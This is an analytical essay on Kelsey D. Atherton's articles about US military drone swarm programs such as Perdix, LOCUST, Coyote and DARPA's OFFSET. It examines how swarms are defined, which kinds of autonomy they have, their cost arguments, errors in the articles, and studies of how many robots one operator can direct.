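# Kelsey D. Atherton's reporting on military drone swarms

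## Atherton's articles on swarms and what the word means

Kelsey D. Atherton is a military technology journalist who reported on drones, robots and other weapons for about a decade. Atherton's reporting on drone swarms consists mainly of seven short articles published between 2016 and 2022, five in the magazine Popular Science and two in the trade outlet C4ISRNET. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions among themselves while pursuing a common task. Six of the articles follow American attempts to build one. The other covers a Turkish attack in Syria that used many drones at once but was not a swarm, according to the analyst Atherton quoted.

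### Career and articles

Atherton started at Popular Science in February 2013. According to the magazine's profile, Atherton was a full-time contributor until October 2016, then a staff writer until September 2017. Atherton later spent two years on the staff of C4ISRNET and was working there by November 2018, when the New York Times Magazine ran Atherton's article on autonomous weapons. Gildea (2018) announced the article in *C4ISRNET’s Kelsey Atherton published in New York Times Magazine*. Atherton then freelanced and wrote a newsletter called Wars of Future Past, and was writing for Popular Science again by early 2021.

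Atherton's career in journalism ended, or at least paused, in November 2023. Atherton then took a full-time job at the Center for International Policy, a think tank, editing its International Policy Journal, as Atherton explained in the July 2025 newsletter post *International Policy Journaling*. Swarms were only part of Atherton's beat. The Popular Science archive of Atherton's articles also includes pieces on ransomware, jetpacks, a stealth motorcycle and the history of timekeeping.

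These are the main swarm articles in order of date, with the kind of evidence behind each:

- 2016, official announcement: *LOCUST Launcher Fires A Swarm Of Navy Drones* (Popular Science), on a video of LOCUST, a Navy research program that launched small drones from tubes.
- January 2017, official announcement: *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* (Popular Science), on Perdix, a swarm of 103 micro-drones that Navy jets released over California.
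- 14 August 2019, field experiment: *Autonomous robots could map battles in real time* (C4ISRNET), on a Georgia exercise in OFFSET, a swarm program run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.
- 4 March 2020, combat: *Turkey's drones are battle tested and ready for export* (C4ISRNET), on the Turkish strike in Syria.
- 2021, official announcement: *The Coyote swarming drone can deploy for aerial warfare—or hurricanes* (Popular Science), on a Navy contract to arm the drone that LOCUST had used.
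- 2022, field experiment: *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm of 130 robots* (Popular Science), on a later OFFSET exercise, at Fort Campbell.
- 2022, field experiment: *The Army is testing out ‘wolfpacks’ of swarming drones* (Popular Science), on EDGE22, an Army aviation exercise in Utah.

These categories are rough. Perdix did fly, and "official announcement" means only that Atherton was working from what the military chose to release, such as a video, a statement or a contract notice. In the field experiments, the drones had to perform a task on a training ground, which is a better test, but the accounts still come largely from the people who ran the experiments. Atherton's main source on the 130 robots was an engineer at Raytheon BBN, the contractor.

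None of the seven articles reports a swarm in combat, since the drones in the Turkish strike had remote pilots. Atherton discusses the decision to attack mainly in a separate essay, *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* (Brookings, 2021). It draws on the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Libya to discuss loitering munitions, weapons that fly over an area looking for a target and destroy themselves in striking it.

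Atherton had an explanation for something close to this lopsidedness. In a 2021 issue of *Wars of Future Past*, Atherton observed that most new military robots and missiles reach the popular press "at their debut, and then fade away". By the time a weapon is in routine use, the enthusiast press has mostly moved on. Atherton was describing the whole trade, but the remark fits the swarm articles, nearly all of which describe a launch, a trial or a contract. Looking back later, Atherton wrote in *Letter From The Editor* that the beat made it easy to see futures full of armed drones and hard to see futures without them.

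The two outlets also have different readers. Popular Science is a general magazine, and Atherton's articles there assume no background. In the one on the 130 robots, Atherton explains that piloting a single drone is hard enough for first flights to end in crashes. C4ISRNET covers defense technology for people who work in the industry. Atherton ended the 2019 article on OFFSET by advising readers who design equipment for present needs to keep an open mind about how swarms might change or hinder what that equipment does. The difference matters when comparing the articles because a phrase that helps a general reader picture a swarm may be too loose to serve as a definition.

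### What separates a swarm from a lot of drones

A group of drones, however large, is a swarm only if the drones coordinate with each other. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, sets the minimum at three drones and describes technology that lets them coordinate, often without direct human control.

A much larger group can fail that test. In 2025 Iran sent more than 100 Shahed drones toward Tel Aviv. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that a Shahed generally cannot transmit information or receive a new course once it is in the air. The drones therefore could not adjust to what was happening around them. They were cheap enough to send in a dense wave, and that density strained the defenders. This is a mass coordinated attack, in which many drones are sent at the same objectives but are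 piloted or programmed separately and do not coordinate among themselves. The term comes from Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, who applied it to the Turkish strike. The word "swarm", he told C4ISRNET, "implies autonomous capabilities and UAVs [unmanned aerial vehicles] coordinating among themselves".

Atherton accepted the distinction and kept to it. In the 2020 article, Atherton stated that the Turkish strike was not a swarm and that swarming autonomy was still a research project. Two years later, in the Popular Science article on EDGE22, Atherton used the term "flurry attacks" for insurgents' use of several drones at once to overwhelm air defenses.

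Atherton's positive descriptions of a swarm are less settled. There are three main ones:

In a 2017 Popular Science article on Perdix, Atherton described swarms as several small flying robots that work together to do a job previously done by a larger craft. In the 2021 Popular Science article on the Coyote, swarming meant synchronizing drones that share a task or take much the same route, with "a single pilot" commanding them all. In 2022, a swarm was described as "almost like a disaggregated airplane", with the sensors and weapons of one aircraft spread over many small ones so that the group can lose some and keep operating.

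The 2017 and 2022 descriptions cover a swarm's purpose, which is to replace one large aircraft and survive losses that would end that aircraft's mission. They explain well why a military would want a swarm, but they don't distinguish swarms from other groups of drones. Turkey's remotely piloted drones also did the work of crewed aircraft and reached their targets after Syrian defenses had shot several down. A reader relying only on the "disaggregated airplane" description could reasonably call that strike a swarm, which Atherton had declined to do.

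The Coyote description comes closer, because Atherton added that the drones coordinate autonomously in flight, even while heading for coordinates that a human has set. Its weak point is the single pilot, since coordination among drones doesn't require exactly one person in charge. War on the Rocks' *Commanding the Swarm* considers dividing the work among several people, with one monitoring the vehicles' health, another setting goals and another approving the use of force. The single pilot is better understood as a benefit of swarming, because it frees other soldiers from flying drones.

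Two experts in distributed systems and military modernization, writing in War on the Rocks, define a swarm more strictly. They exclude light shows, formations in which drones follow a leader, and a hundred drones operated by a single person. They require a group that solves problems together at machine speed and has no single point of failure. By that standard, they had seen no true drone swarm anywhere.

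Perhaps none of the swarms in Atherton's reporting meet the strict standard. The Fort Campbell robots, for instance, communicated through an LTE cell tower that the team had set up and that an enemy could knock out. But the strict standard describes a goal for engineers, and it would leave no word for the machines that militaries were testing. The looser definition, which centers on coordination among the drones, still distinguishes those machines from a salvo of Shaheds.

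DARPA's own account avoids the yes-or-no question. People often think of swarms as large collections of robots, notes DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, about a 2017 contest among students at three US military academies. It then names five defining characteristics, which in plain terms come to the following:

- Number: how many robots there are.
- Agent complexity: how much each robot can do by itself.
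- Collective complexity: how much the robots can do as a group.
- Heterogeneity: how many different kinds of robot take part.
- Human-swarm interaction: how people direct the group and learn what it has found.

These are scales, and DARPA names no point on any of them at which a collection becomes a swarm, but they are still useful for comparison. Perdix was high in number and low in heterogeneity, with 103 drones of one model. The Fort Campbell group was only somewhat larger but mixed six types of robot, including planes, quadcopters and small wheeled vehicles. Atherton's "disaggregated airplane" is mostly about number and, where different drones carry different equipment, heterogeneity. The Coyote description is about collective complexity and human-swarm interaction. The descriptions look inconsistent partly because they are mostly about different things, and no single phrase of Atherton's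 covers all five scales.

### Three things that autonomy can cover

The word "autonomous" appears throughout this reporting, and it can refer to at least three abilities: flying a route, dividing tasks among drones, and choosing whom or what to attack. Bode and Watts (2023), two academics writing about loitering munitions, separate autonomy in mobility from autonomy in targeting. Swarms need a separate category for dividing tasks, which requires more than one drone.

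In a hypothetical example, a soldier with ten drones wants to know what is inside and around a warehouse. The soldier marks the warehouse on a map and orders the group to scout it.

Each drone in a swarm of ten has autonomy in flying if it works out its own path to its destination and avoids power lines and the other nine drones. This is roughly what Atherton saw in Perdix. A human controller gave the swarm objectives and it directed itself to them, but to Atherton it appeared to decide only where to fly.

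Once the drones arrive, one has to watch the loading dock, another has to circle the roof, and a third has to take over when a battery runs low. If software assigns these jobs, the group has autonomy in dividing tasks. According to Atherton's Popular Science article, the planes at Fort Campbell mainly flew over the training area to map it, but the swarm software could also send them where camera coverage was needed.

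If one drone carries explosives and another recognizes a truck at the loading dock, targeting becomes autonomous when the software also chooses the truck as the target. The step from recognizing to choosing can be short. The Fort Campbell robots, which were only scouting, processed images on board and sent back a notification, such as "door" or "hazard", instead of the picture. Atherton warned that automated processing of this kind can carry a significant risk of error. If an armed swarm were built the same way, a person deciding on a strike would be relying on the software's label for what was there.

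A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. In the Brookings essay, Atherton cites the writer Paul Scharre's account of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that can search for a radar and attack it with no human able to intervene. The Harpy does this without help from other drones. Perdix had 103 drones flying together, but Atherton judged that they chose only their own movements. So good coordination in a group of drones does not show that the group selects targets.

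Control by objectives means that an operator sets goals or places for the group, and software decides how each drone moves. The soldier in the example marks the warehouse and leaves the ten flight paths to the software. Atherton contrasted this method with that of the Predator, an older and much larger drone, whose pilot steers one aircraft with a joystick.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve a given decision before the machine acts on it. The soldier approved the trip to the warehouse, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone must approve an attack on the truck. The phrase is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker says which decision needs approval. William Roper, whose Pentagon office developed Perdix, stressed that the swarm had a human in the loop. Atherton reported this but still ended the article wondering how much human control was in the process.

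Supervising a drone gives a person less control than having to approve its actions. When the Navy announced LOCUST in April 2015, it stressed that a human would always be monitoring the drones and able to take over the controls, as Popular Science reported in *The Navy Plans To Launch Swarms Of Drones From Tubes*. A person in that position can stop a drone that is about to do something wrong if they notice in time, but the drone doesn't need their approval to act.

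The difference matters when the radio link fails. Atherton presumed that Perdix could continue to a preset list of objectives after losing contact with its controller, and the ten drones at the warehouse could also keep scouting and dividing up the work. But if a person must approve any attack on the truck, the armed drone must wait until the link returns. Atherton made the same point about loitering munitions in 2021, writing that requiring a soldier's approval makes them less useful where communications fail, which is where militaries would most want them.

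## Official announcements: LOCUST, Perdix and Coyote

The Navy introduced LOCUST in April 2015 with a press release and a video. It had demonstrated the launch and the swarm separately, although a casual viewer could have thought that a swarm had flown out of a launcher. According to the Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015), one demonstration launched Coyote drones from tubes, and in another nine drones synchronized themselves and flew in formation. The two demonstrations may have used different kinds of aircraft. Popular Science described the drones in the swarm footage as flying wings, while the Coyote has a cylindrical body and wings that fold out after launch. The Navy planned to demonstrate a swarm of 30 rapidly launched drones from a ship in 2016.

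The 2015 video ended with a computer-generated battle in which drones marked targets in a village and either fired missiles themselves or guided weapons launched from ships. As the magazine pointed out, this was far beyond what the real Coyote could do. It weighed no more than 13 pounds and could fly for about an hour.

Atherton wrote about a later video, from 2016, in which one drone left the launcher every second. At that rate, the planned swarm of 30 would be in the air in half a minute. The pace matters because small drones can't fly for long. If each launch took a minute, the first Coyote would use up about half of its one-hour flight time before the thirtieth joined it. Program manager Lee Mastroianni explained in Defense One's *The Navy is Preparing To Launch Swarm Bots Out of Cannons* (2015) that the launcher used tubes to get many drones up quickly.

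Atherton noted that the new video "curiously" left out the simulated attack, but added that such attacks were still very much part of the plans for these machines. The omission is weak evidence of the Navy's intentions, since the Navy may simply have had better real footage by then. Atherton's caution was justified, as the 2015 press release had already mentioned offensive missions and the Navy paid for work on an armed Coyote in 2021.

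### The Perdix test, step by step

Perdix began as a student project at MIT, and engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use from 2013. On 26 October 2016 Navy jets released 103 of the drones over China Lake, a weapons range in California. Each weighed 290 grams, according to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. That was Roper's office, which looked for new military uses for existing technology. The flight went roughly like this:

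1. The jets ejected the drones from dispensers that normally release flares. CBS described the jets as flying at almost the speed of sound, but the Department of Defense (2017) put the speed at Mach 0.6, in air at minus 10 degrees Celsius.
2. As each drone came online, it began transmitting its position and what it was doing to the others, as Inverse reported.
3. The drones divided up the mission. People on the ground had ordered a patrol of three square miles, according to 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*, the CBS report on the test, and left the drones to work out how to do it.
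4. The drones drew into a tighter group and flew to a series of waypoints, meeting objectives that a human controller had set.
5. The batteries ran low. A Perdix can fly for a little over 20 minutes.

Roper described the drones as "sharing one distributed brain for decision-making", meaning that they formed a plan by exchanging messages, with no single computer deciding for the group. He showed CBS a simpler case in which eight drones had to fly down a road. They divided the road among themselves, exchanging messages many times a second at first, until they converged on what Roper called a "good enough solution". The aim was to settle quickly on a workable plan rather than search for the best one.

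The swarm also had no leader. When drones follow a leader, an enemy who shoots it down can leave the rest without directions. The Pentagon said the remaining Perdix could adapt when one dropped out, and called this "self-healing". If that description is accurate, Perdix met one requirement of the strict definition of a swarm, that it have no single point of failure. The Fort Campbell robots did not meet this requirement because they relied on a cell tower.

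Coordination gets harder much faster than the number of drones grows. Among n drones there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight drones make 28 pairs and 103 make 5,253. The Pentagon stated that every Perdix communicates with every other. This is possible without 5,253 direct radio links, because a drone can broadcast its position once to all the drones in range, and they can relay it to any that are farther away. If all 103 were in range of each other, a full round of updates would take 103 transmissions, which would still have to share limited radio capacity. Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video* gave bandwidth as the practical limit on a swarm's size. It also reported the view of Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed Duke University's robotics program, that there is no theoretical limit.

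### How much the drones decided

If Roper's account is right, Atherton slightly understates what Perdix did by holding that the drones decided only where to fly, since splitting a road among eight aircraft is also a way of dividing tasks. But the Pentagon's documents support the Popular Science article on the more important point, that Perdix was a breakthrough for autonomy and swarms, "not for lethality". Nothing in them suggests that Perdix chose anything to attack.

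Atherton then imagined similar drones carrying explosives, flying to a given point and crashing into an objective there, and argued, "Developing autonomy is the hard part; turning it into a weapon isn't." That is plausible for drones sent to coordinates a person has picked, but much less so for drones that have to find a moving target and distinguish it from its surroundings.

Atherton wrote that the swarm could presumably work through a preset list of objectives under jamming. The caution was justified, because the Pentagon reported that the test had confirmed the design's reliability under speed, cold and shock, but did not mention jamming. A jammer that cuts off the controller might also cut the links between the drones. Each drone might still fly to its listed places, but the drones would no longer be a swarm because they could not share information or adjust to each other.

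The Pentagon's fact sheet partly answers Atherton's question about how much human control there was. Operators call "plays" from a fixed set, much as a sports coach does, and one play might be to watch a field. The drones decide how to run the play but cannot switch to a different one. An operator can therefore know that the swarm is watching the field without knowing which drone will be over which corner. Mary Walsh, a CBS producer who filmed the tests, said in CBS News' *Capturing the swarm* that even the technicians couldn't control where the drones were going. The fact sheet doesn't explain whether an operator could call off a play halfway through.

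Roper's assurance about a human in the loop doesn't resolve the question either. In the Pentagon's release, Roper said that humans would always be in the loop of the future battle network as a whole. That policy for future systems doesn't identify any decision in the Perdix flight that needed a person's approval, so Atherton had even more reason for doubt than appears in the article.

### Cheap drones and expensive missiles

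Atherton's main argument for swarms is about cost. Atherton wrote in the Perdix article that a Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, costs $18 million and an anti-aircraft missile costs $45,000. If one missile brings down one Reaper, the defender destroys $400 worth of aircraft for every dollar spent. Atherton allowed for "a few" missiles per Reaper, and with three the ratio is still 133 to 1. Firing one missile at each of 103 small drones would cost the defender about $4.6 million.

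The attacker spends less than the defender only if each drone costs less than the $45,000 missile used to shoot it down, and Atherton doesn't give the drones' price. At $4,500 each, the whole swarm would cost $463,500, and the defender would spend ten dollars for every dollar of drone destroyed. At $90,000 each, the defender would spend half of what the drones cost. The Pentagon's fact sheet doesn't give a price either. Slavin, in *Pentagon unveils Perdix micro drone swarm*, called the drones relatively inexpensive, which is believable for aircraft built from commercial parts but isn't enough to calculate a ratio.

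The comparison also leaves out the cost of getting the drones there. A Perdix flying at 40 to 60 knots for 20 minutes covers roughly 13 to 20 nautical miles, so something has to carry it most of the way. A fighter jet did this in the 2016 test. A defender with the sophisticated air defenses Atherton had in mind might prefer to shoot at the jets rather than the drones.

The $4.6 million figure also depends on the defender using a missile on every drone and every missile hitting. Guns fire much cheaper ammunition, and a jammer can disrupt many drones without using any ammunition. But a defender can run out of missiles as well as money, since a battery with 40 missiles can't shoot down 103 drones with them, however little the missiles cost.

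Later events support the basic argument, though for cheap drones in general rather than for swarms. A more recent 60 Minutes program, quoted by AV, a company that sells anti-drone systems, described Iran using cheap, low-tech drones across the Persian Gulf while the United States tried to shoot them down with interceptors costing millions. Cheap drones in large numbers can create that problem without coordination. Coordination also lets surviving drones take over the work of those shot down, which was the other half of Atherton's case for LOCUST.

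### Armed Coyotes for robot boats and submarines

The contract that Atherton covered in 2021 was for "Autonomous Swarm/Strike – Loitering Munitions". Defense Daily's *Raytheon Wins $33 Million For Coyote Block 3 Unmanned Vessel Work* confirms that the Navy announced it on 26 February. The exact sum was $32,853,210, according to Navy Recognition's *Raytheon is awarded a contract with Office of Naval Research* (2021), so Atherton's "almost $33 million" is right. A federal award notice for the same work, reproduced by SAM Daily (2021), lists only $17,200,396, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The government covers the company's costs under the contract and pays a fixed fee on top. The sum was for developing the weapon, so it can't be used to work out the price of one drone.

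Atherton, writing in Popular Science, found it most remarkable that the Navy wanted to launch the drones from robot boats and a robot submarine. Atherton imagines robot ships at the edge of a fleet, sending out Coyotes that scout ahead and turn into weapons if they meet danger. In an attack on a hostile ship, some drones would supply better information about the target and others would stay behind to film the result. The contract announcement mentions reconnaissance and precision strike from ships, but the tactics are Atherton's extrapolation, presented as things that "could" happen.

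The article's last sentence describes robots launched from robots to protect humans who are "(hopefully controlling things remotely)". Earlier in the article, a human commander sends the Coyotes to attack, but "hopefully" suggests Atherton is less sure that humans will be in control. The doubt is fair, because "autonomous strike" could mean that the drones fly themselves to a ship an officer has chosen, or that they choose the ship. Control is even harder with a submarine, because seawater blocks most radio signals, so nobody can easily send or cancel a launch order while it is submerged.

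The contract is evidence of what the Navy wanted, some of which did not yet exist. In a later change to the contract, listed by Defense Daily, the Navy paid Raytheon another $9.7 million for work that included designing and building the submarine's launch tube and supplying drones for a demonstration.

Atherton also reported that the Army had experimented with the Coyote as an interceptor that crashes into other drones. This use gives defenders another alternative to expensive missiles.

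### Errors in the articles

Atherton's account of the Perdix test begins with two Hornets, but the Pentagon's release and fact sheet give the number of jets as three, as does *Preview* from CBS News, which filmed the test. The error has no bearing on how the swarm worked. The number of drones is also a little uncertain, since the Pentagon's figure is 103 but someone in the broadcast counts 104.

The same article wrongly dates the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to the summer of 2015. The study is dated June 2016, and C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) reported its release that August. Atherton had given the right month in an earlier article, Popular Science's *Pentagon Study Scrutinizes The Future Of Autonomous Robot War*. The mistake is understandable, because the board finished gathering information in August 2015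 and a cover memo calls the report the 2014 Summer Study. Atherton's summary, that the board mostly found nonlethal uses for autonomy, matches the earlier article, where Atherton counted one recommendation about a lethal machine among 28, an experimental minefield of armed underwater robots.

The mistake about the Coyote's name is more misleading. According to the 2021 article, the drone was called LOCUST before it was called Coyote. LOCUST was the Navy's program and Coyote was the aircraft, which already had that name when government scientists dropped one into Hurricane Edouard in September 2014. Atherton mentions the hurricane flights later in the article. Treating the two as one machine suggests that the Coyote could do whatever LOCUST achieved. But Mastroianni called himself "platform-agnostic", and future swarms did not have to use Coyotes. The nine-drone formation flight of 2015 is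 therefore weak evidence about the armed Coyote of 2021.

### What a staged demonstration can show

The Perdix flight was much better evidence than an animation or a contract. About a hundred small drones survived ejection from fighter jets and then flew as a group. Roper let a television crew film the test, although he admitted to CBS that he hadn't wanted it to fail on camera. The Pentagon had already flown 90 Perdix missions in an Alaskan exercise in 2015, including a swarm of 20, and more than 670 of the drones in all.

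But a swarm of a hundred drones had flown only once, and a system that fails half the time still has an even chance of working in a single filmed test. When CBS broadcast its report, the engineers still had "reams of data" to analyze, though Roper was already confident that Perdix had passed.

Video is also poor evidence of why drones move as they do. From the ground, 103 drones adjusting to each other can look much as they would on preprogrammed routes. The Pentagon insisted that the Perdix were not preprogrammed, and that may well be true, but viewers could not verify it from the video. A more convincing test would disable ten drones in flight, or change the mission halfway, and measure how long the swarm took to divide up the work again. The Pentagon reported self-healing but published no such figures.

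The public accounts were also not independent of each other. AlterNet pointed out that the Pentagon's statement referred readers to the CBS episode for support, and CBS had filmed the test with the Pentagon's permission. The War Zone's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* criticized the program for not seeking out experts who weren't on the Pentagon's payroll. Atherton worked from the same material, including a photograph taken from the CBS footage, and could question the Pentagon's account but had little means of testing it.

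The Defense Science Board had set a more demanding standard for trust in autonomous systems. Once a machine is deployed, people must be able to tell whether it is working reliably and within its competence, and to act if it isn't. Perdix flew in about the easiest conditions for meeting that standard, over an empty range with its engineers watching from below and nobody trying to interfere.

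## Field experiments: how many drones one person can direct

In June 2019 a group of quadcopters and ground robots had to find a mock city hall in a training town at Fort Benning, Georgia, locate an objective inside it and watch the surrounding area. Each run lasted up to 30 minutes. This was an early experiment in OFFSET, which DARPA began in 2017 to give small infantry units large swarms of air and ground robots. The test was harder than Perdix's flight over an empty range, because buildings block radio signals and camera views.

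In the C4ISRNET article on the experiment, Atherton compared what DARPA wanted to give soldiers with the information a player gets in a strategy video game, and cautioned that building tactics from the new capabilities would "have to come later". The caution holds for tactics in the ordinary military sense, such as what a platoon should do when the robots have checked four rooms out of five. According to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019), the teams were already testing tactics, but DARPA used the word for software routines, such as one that sends robots to form a perimeter around a building. Engineers were still commanding the swarms at the end of 2021. Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, quoted a DARPA contractor who said the next step was to train a soldier to take the engineer's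 place.

Atherton wrote that the program aimed for swarms of up to 250 drones. DARPA's *OFFSET* page gives the goal as "upwards of 250", which makes 250 the minimum.

### One order at Fort Campbell

OFFSET's last field experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the border between Tennessee and Kentucky. DARPA, which ran the program, counts it as the sixth experiment, so that is the better number to use. Raytheon calls it the fifth in an announcement reprinted in Army Recognition's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space demonstrates drone swarm control solution* (2022). The counts probably differ because DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) includes a fire department training site in New York that is not on the Army's list of sites.

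Atherton's account of the test comes from Shane Clark, who led the work at Raytheon BBN. The team's own paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), explains the system in more detail. Together, the two accounts let a reader follow a single order through the system.

The operator wears a virtual reality headset and sees the training town as a 3D model. To scout a building, the operator points at it and picks "Surveil" from a menu. A central program, the dispatcher, then searches for nearby drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. In The Defense Post's *Single Operator Controls 130+ Drones at DARPA Exercise*, Clark said that each drone takes a portion of the building. Each one plans its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies over and descends to look at its part.

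The drone then sends its label for what it found, such as "door" or "hazard", over the team's private LTE network. If the label is "hazard", a red icon flashes at that spot on the operator's map. When a drone's battery runs low, another can take over its job without a new order.

This is control by objectives. Sending labels instead of pictures also saves a lot of radio capacity. The team tried live video in earlier experiments, but the images were poor and the drones often lost their connection, so it stopped using video for most outdoor work.

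The labels were much easier to get right than Atherton's readers might suppose, because DARPA used AprilTags, printed square codes similar to QR codes, to stand for doors, explosives, hostile fighters and so on. A drone only had to read the code and look up its meaning in a table. It didn't have to recognize real objects, so the test did almost nothing to address Atherton's warning about errors in automated processing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognizing real objects could produce more false alarms and give the operator more work.

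Atherton's article is about scouting, but the robots also carried simulated payloads for disabling explosives and capturing fighters, which they used by coming within Bluetooth range of a target. Some targets required several robots at once. Targets could also disable robots, which then had to visit a "medic" before rejoining the mission. For the drones, the medic was a person who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device.

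### What the 130 robots were

Raytheon's operator directed 130 physical vehicles and 30 simulated ones, according to Popular Science. Four of the swarm's six types of vehicle were quadcopters, including 75 3DR Solos. At about $2,000 each, the 130 physical vehicles cost roughly $260,000, which is plausible but perhaps a little high. Adams and colleagues list prices from about $750 for a Solo to $3,900 for the most expensive quadcopter. If the other 55 vehicles cost between $2,300 and $3,900 each, the total would be about $183,000 to $271,000. Neither estimate includes the cell tower or the crew.

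The interface marked simulated drones with a dashed box, although Atherton wrote that the operator could not tell them from the real ones. One operator recalled having to pick out only simulated drones from the launch area, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The simulated drones were also easier to direct, because they always carried out their orders and never got stuck behind each other. Adding 30 of them to the total is therefore weaker evidence of how many drones one person can direct than adding 30 real ones would be.

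Northrop Grumman, the other contractor, had one user control 174 physical platforms, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023). The company said in C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* that its swarm had found about 600 of DARPA's planted items in roughly 20 minutes. Both companies had aimed for more than 200 vehicles per operator, according to Roque's *DARPA hosting final drone swarm demo in November*, but neither reached that number. Taranta and colleagues blame logistics rather than technology for Northrop never reaching 250 in an official experiment.

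DARPA's figure of more than 300 platforms at Fort Campbell combines two separate swarms, one run by Raytheon and the other by Northrop. The swarms operated at the same time, but each company kept to its own half of the town and the teams did not communicate directly. Raytheon's operators could see where Northrop's vehicles were but "largely ignored" them, as one put it.

Even the figure of 130 is hard to interpret, because an operator-to-drone ratio should count the drones one person directs at once, but a company can also count every vehicle in the launch area or every vehicle that flew at some point. On the day important visitors came, for example, a single operator had 91 physical vehicles ready. In the first 35 minutes, 74 of them deployed, many of them more than once, and the number active at any moment fell steeply as simulated enemies disabled them. The operator's total passed 100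 different vehicles only after the visitors had left and the team had added 30 simulated ones.

None of the shifts in Adams and colleagues' tables has 130 physical and 30 simulated vehicles, although the tables don't cover every shift. The shift with the most physical vehicles, 140, had two operators. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* gives a maximum of 250 vehicles deployed at once during the project, but the largest Fort Campbell shift in Adams and colleagues' paper had about 190, about 50 of them simulated.

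### Why group orders matter

A standard formula, which Taranta and colleagues take from earlier research, estimates how many robots one person can handle:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

NT is neglect time, or how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT is interaction time, or how long the operator needs to give it an order. If an order takes 30 seconds and keeps a robot busy for five minutes, the operator can handle (300 + 30) / 30 = 11 robots, within the range of eight to twelve that earlier experiments had found.

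Reaching 130 this way would require each robot to work alone for more than an hour, but the batteries of the drones at Fort Campbell lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If one 30-second order goes to 13 robots instead, each robot takes only 2.3 seconds of the operator's time, and the same formula gives about 131. The operator can direct more robots because the software has taken over dividing up the task.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike and that group orders work. Atherton's article says the operator gave no direct orders to individual drones, which was how the system was meant to be used. In practice, operators sometimes had to choose vehicles one by one because they could not rely on the dispatcher to choose the right ones. One operator called this "not only tedious, but error prone". In the formula, this raises interaction time back to 30 seconds and reduces the number of robots one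 operator can direct to about 11.

### The weaknesses Atherton named

Atherton pointed out that the headset prevents its wearer from seeing nearby danger. At Fort Campbell the operator stood on the second floor of a cinder-block building, with a laptop and two tracking beacons on tripods. The designers assumed that a real operator would also have a command post near the battle. Such a post reduces the danger considerably but makes the system harder for a small infantry unit to carry. The hand controllers worked badly in the cold, so the team kept them inside the operator's clothing or used hand warmers.

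The network was a more serious problem. Atherton wrote that the swarm would be useful only if its network worked, and this one kept failing even with no enemy attacking it. On 17 November the LTE system had to be restarted repeatedly during the first hour and a half of a shift, and each restart meant restarting all the vehicles too. At another point the robots' position reports were at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," one operator recalled.

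Northrop used a mesh network instead, in which robots can pass messages directly to each other. Taranta and colleagues argue that Raytheon's design increased the risk of collisions, because two neighboring robots could communicate only if both had a connection to the tower. Raytheon was their competitor, but they were writing from experience, since Northrop had also started with fixed access points and had found large dead zones among the concrete buildings.

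Atherton also qualified the main conclusion, writing that managing swarms could be as easy as "point and click" if the results could be repeated outside a controlled site. Conditions were not fully controlled even at this site. In gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, 3DR Solos began falling out of the sky almost as soon as they launched.

A large crew also supported the single operator, so there were fewer than 174 robots for each person involved. Atherton mentions the safety spotters, but other people swapped batteries, ran the dispatcher and relayed messages. Northrop divided its crew into five roles: a commander who planned the mission, an operator who turned the plan into orders, an engineer who monitored the robots' health, a field operations officer and field support staff. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer field staff as the technology matures.

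### Measuring the operator's workload

Adams and colleagues studied whether directing the Raytheon swarm overwhelmed the operator. They answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, whether one person can supervise such a swarm, but their data came from only two operators over 12 shifts. Because of rain, four of those shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. Both operators had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017.

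The operators wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A separate meter measured noise. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these readings into an estimate of overall workload. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the operators also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

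Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were in overload and none were in underload. The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. Overload was more common under pressure, making up 16 percent of the estimates during the 35 minutes when the visitors were watching and less than 5 percent afterwards.

Overload had little to do with the number of robots. The shift with the highest share of overload, 72 of 761 estimates, took place in the hotel with 26 simulated vehicles. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while an operator was trying to send orders to 30 simulated vehicles through a failing system. Problems with the system seem to have been at least as demanding for operators as directing a large swarm.

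The headset left no room for an eye tracker, however, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload. They assumed it stayed constant, using an average from an existing model of one person supervising one large drone. Visual workload would probably rise the most as more robots fill the map, so the study is poorly suited to showing that a hundred robots are no harder to watch than thirty. The noise meter also failed often, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values drawn around the average.

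The study also didn't compare the same mission with larger and smaller swarms, or score how well the swarm performed. It provides good evidence that two experts could direct dozens of real robots for hours and not be overloaded for most of that time, but it doesn't show how a newly trained soldier would do.

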